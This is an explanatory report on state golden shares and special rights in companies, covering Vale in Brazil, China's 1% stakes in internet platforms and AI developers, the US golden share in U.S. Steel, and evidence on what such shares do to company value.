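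When Lula returned to office in 2023, his government wanted Guido Mantega, a former finance minister, to run Vale. It dropped the idea in January 2024 after investors reacted badly. In March a director, José Luciano Penido, resigned, complaining of political influence on the succession. In August the board unanimously chose Gustavo Pimenta, Vale's finance chief. Gazeta's *Lula diz que Vale é como 'cachorro com muito dono'* describes a parallel contest between candidates linked to two of Lula's ministers, Fernando Haddad and Alexandre Silveira. The government may have had less influence because it did not agree on a candidate.

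The next day Lula compared Vale to a dog with many owners, which dies of hunger or thirst because each thinks another has fed it. He complained that nobody was in charge when the government wanted compensation for the 2015 dam disaster at Mariana, caused by a company that Vale half owned. He had a point, since a company with thousands of small shareholders has no single owner to hold accountable. The government's veto over Vale's name and head office did not make the government such an owner.

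The government's influence over Vale comes through Previ, the pension fund for employees of the state-controlled Banco do Brasil, rather than through the golden share. Previ is a large shareholder in Vale and votes its ordinary shares. In June 2026 it asked for the removal of Vale's chairman, Daniel Stieler, whom it had nominated to the board during Bolsonaro's presidency. Stieler resigned, and the shareholders met on 22 July to replace him.

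Temóteo (2026), in *Governo recruta Ollie na disputa que pode mudar o destino da Vale*, described the election of Vale's chairman as a contest between Lula's government and the market. The fund Previ backed Manuel Lino Silva de Sousa Oliveira, known as Ollie, who had been an independent director since 2021. He won by 1.97 billion votes to 1.06 billion, according to Exame's *Novo 'chairman' da Vale reforça foco em disciplina financeira* (2026). But Previ lost its own seat on the board, because its nominee for the vacancy got only 628.5 million votes, against 2.4 billion for the board's candidate.

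Oliveira has spent much of his career in mining finance, at companies such as Anglo American and De Beers, so his election is weak evidence that the government now controls Vale. *Oposição quer CPI contra cargos do PT e avanço de Lula* (Silva, 2026) reported the day after the vote that the opposition disagreed and wanted a parliamentary inquiry.

### Giving the shares up

The government had considered giving up its golden shares shortly before its talks with Boeing. In September 2017 Henrique Meirelles, Temer's finance minister, wanted to end the vetoes at Embraer, Vale and IRB, a reinsurance company. He believed that they lowered the value of the companies and of the government's stakes in them, according to *Brazil seeks end to veto power in some companies, Valor says*. The federal audit court began to examine the question that month. Three months later Temer was using the Embraer share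 to bargain with Boeing.

By 2026 the political argument was about whether the state should have more influence. *Lula quer juntar Petrobras e Vale em novo empreendimento de mineração* (Casado, 2026) reported in August that Lula, who was running for re-election and talking of his "dreams of renationalization", wanted Vale to join the state-controlled oil company Petrobras in a new mining venture. His government was also pressing Vale to invest more and create jobs, and the company responded with a plan for the whole mining industry, according to TNOnline's *Vale lança plano para destravar mineração*. Vale's special shares give the government no power to require either the venture or the investment. Vale's shareholders last amended its bylaws in April 2026, to update its capital figures, and the list of vetoes still includes the railways and ports.

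## What does a 1% state share do in a Chinese internet company?

China's version of the golden share, called a "special management share", is a stake of about 1% that a state body takes in an internet or media company, with a board seat and special rights. Much of the arrangement rests on private agreements, so it is harder to examine than the Brazilian government's veto rights in Vale, which anyone can read in the company's bylaws. China has used its shares mainly to influence what people read and watch online, while Brazil, France and Britain mostly used theirs to influence who owned a company or what it did with its mines, pipelines and factories.

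### From party policy to the first stakes

The data company Sayari (2026) traces the idea to a 2013 reform proposal by Xi Jinping. A government fund would buy a small minority stake in a large media company or one of its subsidiaries. The company could then raise money from Chinese and foreign investors and compete abroad without the state losing all control. Unlike the privatized British companies, China's big internet companies were private from the beginning, so the state had to buy its shares.

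The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the idea into rules that took effect in June 2017. Article 6, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), makes qualifying online news providers "subject to a special management share system". It leaves the details to separate rules from the regulator and does not specify the stake's size, price or rights. The 2017 rules define news broadly, as reporting and comment on politics, the economy, the military, foreign affairs and sudden social incidents. They cover apps, forums, blogs, messaging tools and live streaming, so they can apply to a social network that employs no journalists.

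Some companies already had such shareholders by then. At Yidian Zixun, a news app, a mid-level official from Beijing's internet regulator worked in the company's office as a special board member and could veto editorial decisions, according to an unnamed person quoted in Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms* (2017). Another person, whom the government had consulted on the plan, expected state-owned firms to invest in small startups and government-backed funds to handle larger deals. The biggest companies might "donate" shares.

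### Where the 1% sits

Weibo, a social network similar to X, is the easiest case to follow because its shares are listed in New York and Hong Kong, so it has to describe its structure to investors. Those investors own part of Weibo Corporation, a Cayman Islands holding company, but not the Chinese company that runs the platform. Chinese law caps foreign ownership of most services of this kind at 50%, and the 2017 rules bar foreign investors from online news companies.

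The platform therefore belongs to a mainland company, Beijing Weimeng, which holds the internet content licence, a culture permit and the domain names, including weibo.com. According to Weibo's annual report for 2025, filed on the Hong Kong stock exchange's HKEXnews site, four employees of Weibo or its affiliate Sina own 99% of Weimeng. They have pledged their shares and handed over their voting power under contracts that let the Cayman company control Weimeng without owning it. A state-owned company, WangTouTongDa, holds the other 1%.

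Where the state holds its 1% matters more than the size of the stake. If an American fund bought most of Weibo Corporation, it could replace that Cayman Islands company's board, but the platform would still need Weimeng's licence and the state's director would still sit on Weimeng's board. The Chinese government therefore does not have to limit how much of the listed company anyone can own, as Britain did at Jaguar and BAA, to keep its director at the company that holds the licence.

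The stake is probably worth little as an investment. Weimeng's contracts include exclusive technical service agreements, which companies with this structure generally use to move income from the licence holder to subsidiaries that the foreign-owned parent controls.

A 1% shareholder with one director cannot outvote the other shareholders or directors. Any power to stop a decision must come from a special right in the company's articles or a shareholder agreement, or from the director's position as a representative of the body that regulates the company.

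### ByteDance, Weibo and Alibaba

These stakes have spread from news apps to some of China's largest platforms, according to corporate registries and company filings.

| Group | Mainland unit | Date | Buyer | State's director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng | April 2020 | WangTouTongDa | One of three |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | WangTouZhongWen | Wu Shugang, one of three |
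| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | January 2023 | A company under the China Internet Investment Fund | Zhou Mo |

All three buyers trace back to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up in 2016, as Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters. The fund owns the buyer of the ByteDance stake jointly with the state broadcaster and an investment arm of the Beijing city government, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021).

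ByteDance owns TikTok, but the state bought its stake in a Chinese subsidiary, not in the holding company above it. ByteDance told the South China Morning Post that the subsidiary relates to some of its video and information platforms in China and holds some of the licences they need. The state paid 2 million yuan, then about $300,000, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese government builds stake in TikTok-owner ByteDance* (2021). The subsidiary was then raising its registered capital, the sum its shareholders formally commit, from 10 million to 200 million yuan. The state therefore paid exactly 1% of the new registered capital, a token sum similar to the £1 that British ministers paid and not far from the donation predicted in 2017.

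The registry entries for Alibaba show the stake and the new director, Zhou Mo, but not the reason for them. Two unnamed people told reporters, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the regulator wanted tighter control over content at Alibaba's video streaming service, Youku, and its web browser, UCWeb. That is plausible, since a regulator of online content has little other reason to want a seat at a video company. But that would explain only the motive. The registry entries cannot confirm what Zhou Mo may veto or whether he or she has ever used a veto. The claim of an editorial veto at Yidian Zixun also relies on one unnamed person.

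The evidence on Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is weaker. In 2021 tech investors and corporate lawyers in China told Oster and Osawa, writing for The Information, that Tencent, Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou would probably be next. They were right about Alibaba, but their forecast doesn't show that the state has a stake in Tencent or what rights a stake would carry.

### New control, or old control in a new form?

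The Chinese government had a great deal of power over these companies before it owned any part of them. Under the 2017 rules, a news provider needs a licence, which lasts three years. Its editor-in-chief must be a Chinese citizen, and the company must register the appointment with the regulator. If it changes its editor-in-chief or its shareholding structure, it must go back to the body that issued the licence. It must also report any new feature that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, so that the feature can undergo a security assessment. Licensing already gives officials something like the say over owners that other governments got from a golden share, along with a say over editors, which those governments did not have.

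The fines in the rules are small, at most 30,000 yuan, but the regulator can also suspend a provider's news updates. Weibo warns investors that the government may close its site or revoke its licences over content. Chinese company law also provides for Communist Party organizations inside companies. Oster and Osawa describe the ByteDance stake as part of an effort to oversee online media that began well before the crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021.

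Weibo's removal of its celebrity rankings supports this reading. In August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration told platforms to cancel all celebrity rankings as part of a campaign against disorderly online fan groups, and Weibo removed its "star power list". The notice applied to every platform, whether or not the state held shares in it.

A director could still add to the government's control. Regulators usually act once a post or feature exists, or once a company reports it, while a director can hear about a plan earlier and object in private. Regulators' other tools are also drastic, such as suspending a platform that millions of people use every day, while a quiet objection from a director has almost no downside for the government. This is the strongest case for calling the share a new means of control, but it depends on the subsidiary's board making the decisions that matter. The board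 of a licence-holding company with three directors may mostly sign papers, while executives elsewhere in the group decide what the recommendation algorithm promotes.

Companies might also gain from having the state as a shareholder, because officials who know what a platform is doing may be less likely to punish it suddenly. Weibo's experience gives this only modest support. It had a state shareholder 16 months before the order on celebrity rankings but had to obey the order like everyone else, and in its report for 2025 it still warns of fines, suspensions and lost licences. The 1% stake also does not qualify Weimeng for a licence to transmit audio and video programmes, which requires a company to be wholly state-owned or state-controlled. Nobody can observe, though, how officials would have treated Weibo without the stake.

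Any study comparing companies before and after the state bought a share would have the same problem. When the state bought its share in ByteDance in April 2021, regulators were opening antitrust investigations, cancelling deals and issuing new guidance across the technology sector, NDTV reported. Any of these could have caused a later fall in ByteDance's growth or a rise in deleted posts. Comparing ByteDance with platforms that had no state shareholder would help only a little, because the state chose the companies with the largest audiences.

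The Chinese government could probably already impose its wishes on these companies before it held the share. The share may have made that power easier to use, including at an early stage.

### State money in AI developers

State funds have also bought into Chinese companies that train AI models, but most of these purchases look like venture capital. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, as tension with the United States grew. State money has helped fill the gap.

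The main vehicle is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the industry and finance ministries launched in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. It has never published a list of its investments. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally by the Chinese trade publication 战投观察, identifies about 16 of them from registries and press reports. They include 0.28% of DeepSeek, about 1.14% of Kuaishou's video generator Kling, and a leading role in a funding round of more than $3.5 billion for Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

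DeepSeek has the closest thing to a golden share. It refused outside money until 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan in a round designed to keep its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in control. Investors such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested through a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly, with votes and no lock-up, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. That account comes from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it at the time.

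Registry records have since confirmed part of it. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the fund appeared as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, next to a partnership holding about 8.52%. The partnership's members include Tencent and CATL.

The price suggests that this was an ordinary purchase. The fund paid about 1 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), which values DeepSeek at roughly 350 billion yuan. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reported that a luggage maker that had invested indirectly in the same round disclosed figures implying a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. The state fund paid about the same price as private investors, whereas at ByteDance it had paid only the nominal value.

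The reported terms of the state's stake in DeepSeek include neither a veto nor a right to appoint a director, and 0.28% of the votes cannot decide anything against a founder who controls most of the company. The terms therefore do not support the conclusion of the ciw.news newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* that the state now has direct governance over DeepSeek's model plans, licensing and foreign deals. The article is more convincing when it argues that foreign customers and regulators may take the state's exceptional position as further evidence that DeepSeek is close to Beijing.

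The exception is still odd, because a fund interested only in financial returns would hardly need a vote this small. It may have wanted a symbolic place on the shareholder register, or its own rules may have prevented it from joining a partnership run by a founder. The fund could also have unreported rights, since DeepSeek is a private company with no routine duty to disclose them.

State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second round, in October 2026, compared with 2% of the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. Their roughly 28 billion yuan would buy about 5% of the company at the 500 billion yuan valuation Reuters reported in July. If they invested through Liang's partnership on the first round's terms, that 5% carries no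 votes.

The China Internet Investment Fund, the investor behind the 1% stakes in Weibo, ByteDance and Alibaba, also invests in AI. 战投观察 counts at least 36 AI companies among the 100 in the fund's portfolio, including six model developers. In 2018 the fund led a 600 million yuan funding round for the speech technology company Unisound, which listed in Hong Kong in 2025. A company that has the fund as a shareholder has therefore not necessarily granted a special management share.

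China also needs such shares in AI developers less than a government with weaker regulatory powers would. Weibo's annual report describes a "relatively vague but broad obligation" on network operators to help the security authorities with criminal investigations and national security. An AI company that runs an online service in China would have the same duty, whoever owns it.

DeepSeek has begun preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to the AsiaOne report. A prospectus would normally have to describe any special shareholder rights, so the terms of the state's 0.28% stake may become public.

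## What did the US government get in U.S. Steel, and how has it used it?

The US government got its first golden share in June 2025, in return for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The terms are easier to check than those of the Chinese shares because U.S. Steel filed its new charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The charter lets the government veto plant closures, investment cuts and low prices. It is disputed whether the government has used any of these vetoes. Press reports described a veto in September 2025 over a plant in Granite City, Illinois, but the company's chief executive says there was no veto.

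### From a blocked sale to a golden share

Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel in December 2023. That was 40% above the market price and far more than the $35 that Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival, had offered in August, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 article in the Harvard Law Review. Shareholders approved the sale by a large majority in April 2024. But the United Steelworkers union wanted an American owner, and 2024 was an election year. President Joe Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and Donald Trump all opposed the sale.

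Because the buyer was foreign, the deal went to CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the committee review foreign purchases of American businesses and impose conditions to reduce a threat to national security. The president can prohibit a purchase. The committee agreed that this purchase posed a threat but could not agree on conditions that would address it, and in December 2024 it referred the decision to President Biden. He prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025, in an order that let later presidents reconsider the decision.

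The companies went to court, while Japan's prime minister and Republicans in Congress lobbied Trump. In April he told the committee to start its review again, and on 13 June he issued a new order, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*. Trump affirmed Biden's finding that the buyers might threaten national security but added that conditions could adequately reduce the risk. He kept Biden's prohibition on the purchase, with an exception if the companies sign a national security agreement close to the government's draft and "remain in compliance thereafter". In principle, a breach years later could bring the prohibition back.

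Nippon Steel completed the purchase on 18 June for nearly $15 billion and now owns U.S. Steel outright. The White House called the deal a "partnership", but Fortune (2025) reported that Nippon had always said it wanted full ownership.

The national security agreement is confidential, but the companies published a summary. Nippon promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel, maintain its American production capacity, and put US citizens on its board and in key management jobs. The agreement also required U.S. Steel to issue the golden share.

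### What the charter says

The golden share is one share of Class G preferred stock. The government cannot sell or transfer it and gets no money from it, according to the law firm Cravath. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2025), explains that the share lets the government appoint and remove one director, who is described as independent. The government's veto rights are in Article VI of the charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces from the June 2025 filing.

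| Decision that needs the government's written consent | End date |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter, except as the national security agreement provides | None |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home out of the United States | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investments | None |
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works | 18 June 2027 |
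| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Departing from the Treasury and Commerce Departments' recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Making a material purchase of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None |
| Selling steel, on average over six months, at less than 85% of a published market price | None |
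| Accepting direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from commercial loans and research money in Japan | None |
| Materially changing where the company gets its raw materials and steel in the United States | None |

The share is "perpetual," as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when he announced its terms, but the vetoes that matter most to steelworkers expire. The one over Granite City ends in June 2027, two years after the deal. The plant vetoes also make exceptions for temporary idling and for events outside the company's control, so a dispute over a closure could depend on what counts as temporary.

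Lutnick also said that the company would need consent to "transfer production or jobs outside the United States", but Article VI does not list this. The veto over closing plants would let the government block much of it until 2035, and the confidential agreement may cover the rest.

The price rule has no equivalent in the British, French or Brazilian golden shares. If the market price of a type of steel averages $900 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel needs government consent to sell it at an average below $765. The rule is presumably meant to stop a foreign owner from undercutting American steelmakers until they fail. It therefore protects competitors such as Cleveland-Cliffs, possibly at the expense of companies that buy steel. The sourcing rule is much weaker than it looks, because it exempts changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers, and a company could claim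 that about almost any change.

U.S. Steel's charter declares anything done without the required government consent "null and void ab initio", meaning void from the start. A court might still protect someone who had bought a steel plant in good faith, but a careful buyer would read the charter and ask to see the consent first. At Royal Mail, by contrast, the government's veto does not affect the company's legal capacity to deal with outsiders.

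### A veto held by Donald Trump

Article VI requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" whenever Trump is president. At any other time, the company needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce Departments, which monitor the national security agreement. Spotlight PA (2025) reported a White House statement that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". The charter contradicts this, because it gives no later president a veto. A later president could still influence the decision through the two departments' secretaries, whom presidents choose.

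In November 2025 Trump delegated his powers of consent under the golden share to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). He also appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, to the government's seat on the board. Each man serves for as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The letter cites the sixth restated version of the charter, while the text filed in June was the fifth, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Some details of the vetoes may therefore have changed.

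Shapiro works for the government, so he is hardly independent of it, though he is independent of U.S. Steel's management. His appointment came two months after the argument over Granite City. If he was the first to fill the seat, as the letter suggests, the government had nobody on the board when the company decided to stop work there.

### Granite City

In early September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Lutnick heard about the plan and called David Burritt, the chief executive. Lutnick said he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources summarized in Paoli (2025), *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*. Within days the company reversed its decision and said it was "pleased to have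 found a solution" that kept the plant processing steel slabs.

The Harvard article treats this as a use of the share, in which the administration exercised "its right to veto such plant closures". It cites a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette story from the day after the Journal's report and a television interview with Lutnick, so it adds little independent evidence that the veto took place. The article's claim that the government has already exercised its rights depends on the veto having taken place, but its legal analysis does not.

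In January 2026, Burritt denied that the president had vetoed a closure, although Trump had claimed to have done so. He told CBS News (*CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*) that the company had just restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. He accepted that the company would need approval to close a plant, but also said that nothing in the golden share "prevents us from doing what we want to do". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the company never wants to close a plant. In April he told Semafor (*US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*, 2026) that the share had not changed the company's strategy.

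In June 2026, at an event marking a year since the sale, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had exercised the share or indirectly influenced the company's decisions. "A little bit," he replied, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He indicated that the government had not needed to use the share because the two sides had mostly agreed. He described its approach as "noses in, fingers out" and said that when the company considers cuts, officials talk to it about ways to grow instead.

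The accounts are consistent if Lutnick threatened a veto and the company gave in before the government issued one. Burritt could then truthfully say that there was no veto, and Lutnick that the government had a little influence. Even in the Journal's version, Lutnick says what Trump will do, and nobody describes a written request for consent or a refusal. Both men also had reasons to shade the story. Lutnick could take credit for saving a plant, while Burritt wanted to show that Nippon had not bought a company run from Washington. On this reading, the US, like Britain, has never issued a formal veto, and the share worked as a threat, as it did when Nigel Lawson bargained with BP over Britoil.

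The threat's effect is harder to judge. The company had promised to keep paying the 800 workers, so their wages were not immediately at risk. The blast furnace restarted a few months later, and Burritt's explanation is plausible, since Trump's steep tariffs on imported steel had given American mills more business. If demand was about to recover, U.S. Steel might have reopened an idle plant anyway. But a plant that has stopped completely is harder to restart, and the company did not seem to expect a recovery when it announced the shutdown.

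The tariffs also make it hard to credit the golden share alone. Lutnick's department enforces them, and Burritt calls them a "game changer". A steel company that depends on the commerce secretary for protection from imports would probably listen to him even if he had no veto, though the share did give him a specific legal right to cite on the phone.

### The 2026 union talks

The next test was the union's contract, due to expire on 1 September 2026. The United Steelworkers had opposed both the sale and the golden share, partly because Nippon might move work to non-union plants. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law report carried by Portside, points out that the golden share does nothing to stop that.

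Labour scholars quoted in the report disagreed about how the share would affect the talks. Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University thought it would help the union, which could start from protections it would normally have to bargain for. But he called it a "wild card" under a president who does not define himself by support for unions. Lee Howard Adler of Cornell thought the limits on the company's choices would slow the talks. The report also noted that a company that needs permission to change its investment plans might be more cautious about promising higher wages and health benefits. Susan Schurman of Rutgers expected the share to affect Cleveland-Cliffs, which was negotiating with the same union and might have to match U.S. Steel's protections even though no president had a veto over Cleveland-Cliffs.

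U.S. Steel opened in July by offering a five-year contract that raised wages by about 18.2%, according to its *U. S. Steel Presents United Steelworkers with Initial Labor Agreement Proposal* (2026). The union did not accept, and the two sides extended the old contract while they negotiated. On 19 November they reached a tentative four-year agreement covering about 11,200 workers. It would raise base pay by about 17%, keep health care free of premiums and pay each worker $4,000 if members approve it, according to U.S. Steel's *Forging Our Future* (2026). If both wage figures are compounded, the agreement raises pay by about 4% a year, compared with about 3.4% in the July offer. In early December the company still described the agreement as tentative.

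The new contract also commits the company to spend $4.5 billion at sites where the union represents the workers. The union said this gives more security than the national security agreement alone (WPXI, *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract*, 2026). The union has a good case, because the government's veto protects the total investment, but not the share spent at union sites. The contract covers 13 facilities in six states, but none in Arkansas, where U.S. Steel has been expanding its Big River campus, as Burritt (2026) told Congress. Without the contract, the company could have met much of its promise to the government by building there.

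Some of the $4.5 billion may be money Nippon had already promised. Nippon has to spend or commit about $11 billion by the end of 2028, and by June 2026 U.S. Steel was planning a $2.5 billion mill at its Edgar Thomson plant in Pennsylvania. Even so, the union gained a right it can enforce itself, whereas it has no say over the golden share and cannot make an official use it.

The announcements of the deal do not mention any government role in the talks. The golden share may still have influenced the talks by making it harder for the company to threaten some closures, but the union got the protection it most wanted through bargaining.

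### Would a court strike it down?

The Harvard article argues that the share is lawful and useful. Section 721 lets the government "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to deal with a national security risk. It also bars courts from reviewing the president's finding that a risk exists.

The only binding decision on the limits of Section 721 is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, from a federal appeals court in Washington in 2014. Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that Ralls had a right to be told of the action against it, to see the unclassified evidence and to respond to it, but did not claim any power to decide whether the wind farms were a threat. The parties settled in 2015.

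A company could argue that the government used an unfair procedure, but it might win only a second hearing before the same president. It could also argue that a condition in the agreement violated a constitutional right, although the article finds no such right at stake in the U.S. Steel terms. The remaining argument is that the conditions do not "resolve" the security concern, which the statute requires them to do, but the government defines that concern.

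This seems right as a prediction about the courts. The price rule is the weakest point, because it isn't obvious how a minimum price for steel makes Japanese ownership safer. Nippon would be the natural party to challenge the terms, but it agreed to them. It also owns all the ordinary shares, so no outside shareholders bear the cost of the vetoes, whereas outside shareholders may have done so when the French state bargained over Bull.

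The article relies heavily on that consent, and says that a company can always abandon its deal if it dislikes the conditions. Nippon could do so until 18 June 2025, but it has since paid nearly $15 billion and can now leave only by selling U.S. Steel or persuading the government to give up the share.

### Enforcement, investors and the president

Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council doubts that the government can enforce the share and calls its options "relatively weak", but the Harvard article argues that the statute makes the terms enforceable. The government's formal remedies look strong, since the charter voids forbidden acts and Trump's order makes the purchase depend on continued compliance. The second remedy, though, would be too drastic to use easily over a delayed investment or a few months of low prices. A veto also can't make a company run a plant well. U.S. Steel could keep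 a site open with few orders and little maintenance, and the government would have to argue that this amounted to idling it.

Other critics worry that golden shares will deter foreign investors. The Harvard article partly agrees. It argues that golden shares suit deals of moderate risk, because the most dangerous purchases should be prohibited and the prospect of a permanent government role may scare off harmless buyers. It is hard to judge how risky the U.S. Steel deal was. The trade analyst Scott Lincicome, whom Techdirt quotes, says that the American military needs very little domestic steel and gets none from U.S. Steel. If he is right, the first American golden share went to a low-risk deal, where the article argues a golden share may do harm.

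Nippon was not deterred, but it had unusual reasons to stay, since buying U.S. Steel let it sell in the American market without paying Trump's tariffs. Burritt argues that the agreement gives him more certainty than he had when the company was listed, because he knows how much it must spend and by when. That is a fair point about the investment commitments but not about the vetoes, because he cannot know how a future official will decide on a request.

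The article's best argument for the share is its flexibility. A security agreement usually sets fixed rules, while the holder of a golden share can listen to the company and allow a closure that makes sense. The same flexibility worries critics of presidential power. Article VI sets no test for refusing consent and no deadline for answering, and it doesn't require the government to give reasons. European judges struck down France's share in Elf largely because it gave the minister similar discretion, but they upheld Belgium's pipeline shares, which came with deadlines and court review. The American version also names one politician, which Techdirt calls the "personal capture" of a company's governance.

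Trump's delegation to Kimmitt makes the arrangement more like normal oversight, but Trump can withdraw it at any time. Lutnick told the June audience that Burritt can settle problems in a short phone call with him or with Trump. Such calls are convenient, but they leave no record that outsiders could use to judge whether the government was protecting steel supplies or, for example, helping a friendly region before an election.

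### Intel, MP Materials and other stakes

The administration has also bought ordinary stakes in companies. Paoli reports that an $8.9 billion stock deal made the federal government the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, and another made the Defense Department the largest shareholder in MP Materials, America's leading rare earth miner. Nvidia and AMD gave the government no shares but agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China.

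Unlike the U.S. Steel share, these stakes can make or lose money for the government. But while the government can block a factory closure at U.S. Steel, being Intel's largest shareholder would not by itself let it do the same there. It could try to persuade Intel's directors, or vote against them with whatever votes its agreement with the company allows.

By November 2025 the federal stakes were worth "$10 billion and counting", according to a New York Times headline cited in the Harvard article. Most of that is the Intel stake. The U.S. Steel share adds nothing to the total, but it gives the government its clearest right to overrule a company.

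## Do golden shares lower a company's value or its investment?

U.S. Steel left the stock market on the day its golden share took effect, so its share price can't be used to measure the golden share's effect on its value, as Schaeffer's Investment Research (2026) points out. Economists have learned more from Europe's privatized companies. A cap on shareholdings keeps bidders away and costs shareholders money, at least while bidders are interested. The evidence on company performance and investment is much weaker.

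### What a veto should do to the price

Part of a share's price reflects the chance that somebody will offer more for it. Suppose a company would be worth 100 if nobody could ever bid for it, and investors see a 20% chance of a bid at a 40% premium. Their expected gain is 20% of 40, or 8, so the company trades at 108. If a veto would stop half of such bids, the expected gain falls to 4 and the company trades at 104, a little under 4% less.

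The loss is smaller if a bid was unlikely anyway. A government might also use its veto to get a better price, as may have happened when Telefónica paid about 5% more for Vivo. But in the example, the remaining bidders would have to offer an 80% premium to make up for the lost bids. Average premiums are between 20% and 40%, according to *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by the British consultancy Oxera for the European Commission.

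A veto on takeovers may also make managers complacent, because nobody can buy the company and replace them. Oxera cites work by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that the return on capital fell by nearly 1% after anti-takeover laws were introduced in the United States. Other economists, including Jeremy Stein, argue that fear of a takeover makes managers sacrifice long-term projects to raise this year's profit. If so, some protection could make a company more valuable.

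Lenders might also take a golden share as a sign that the government would rescue the company in a crisis. They would then charge it less interest, which helps shareholders. The theory therefore gives a clear prediction about takeover premiums but not about the total effect.

### Event studies and the British utilities

Economists often look for such effects with an event study. They take the change in a share's price around a piece of news and subtract the change they would have expected without it, often the movement of the whole market. If a share rises 6% on a day when the market rises 1%, its "abnormal return" is 5%. The method works only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened at the same time.

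Oxera used it on the British electricity and water companies. The golden shares in the 12 regional electricity companies expired on 31 March 1995, and their share prices did not move unusually that day. Investors had known the date since privatization in 1990.

Prices had risen on 14 December 1994, when the conglomerate Trafalgar House said it was considering a bid for one of the companies, Northern Electric, in expectation of the expiry. Northern Electric's abnormal return that day was 10%. The other 11 companies, which had no bidder, gained 6.6% on average, and nearly 10% in total within a few days. By the arithmetic of the example above, prices would rise 10% if investors raised their estimate of the chance of a bid at a 40% premium by 25 percentage points.

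The water companies' shares reacted less. When the French company Lyonnaise des Eaux announced a bid for Northumbrian Water in March 1995, Northumbrian's shares rose 18% in a day and those of the other water companies rose about 3%.

This is good evidence that the 15% limit had been holding back takeovers, especially since nearly all the electricity companies soon had new owners. It is a weaker measure of what the golden shares cost, because Trafalgar's bid also drew attention to how profitable the companies were. On 7 March 1995 the electricity regulator said he was considering tighter price controls, and the companies lost 16% on average in a day, more than they had gained in December. Some of what bidders were willing to pay may therefore have come from overcharged customers, so losing it would have hurt shareholders without making the economy poorer. The limit also lasted only five years,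 so for many shareholders it only delayed the premium. A permanent limit would presumably cost them more.

### Court rulings that removed the shares

If golden shares reduce a company's value, its share price should rise when a court strikes one down. Oxera looked for this effect at companies facing action by the Commission and mostly didn't find it. BAA's shares made abnormal gains around the May 2003 ruling and again in September, when the government announced that it would redeem its special share, but the gains had almost disappeared 20 trading days later. Portugal Telecom's shares fell on the day of the 2002 ruling against Portugal, when investors were worried about elections in Brazil. Shares in the Dutch telephone company KPN fell 2% when the Commission took the Netherlands to court.

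These results don't show that the rights were harmless. The Commission began investigating Portugal in 1994, so investors had years to anticipate the ruling. If share prices already reflected it, they would not have moved when the judges announced it.

The exception was Cimpor, a Portuguese cement company. Its shares jumped in June 2000 when it received a takeover bid that was conditional on the government giving up its special rights. But it is hard to separate how much of the jump was an ordinary takeover premium from how much reflected what investors thought the end of the rights was worth.

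### Comparing companies with and without golden shares

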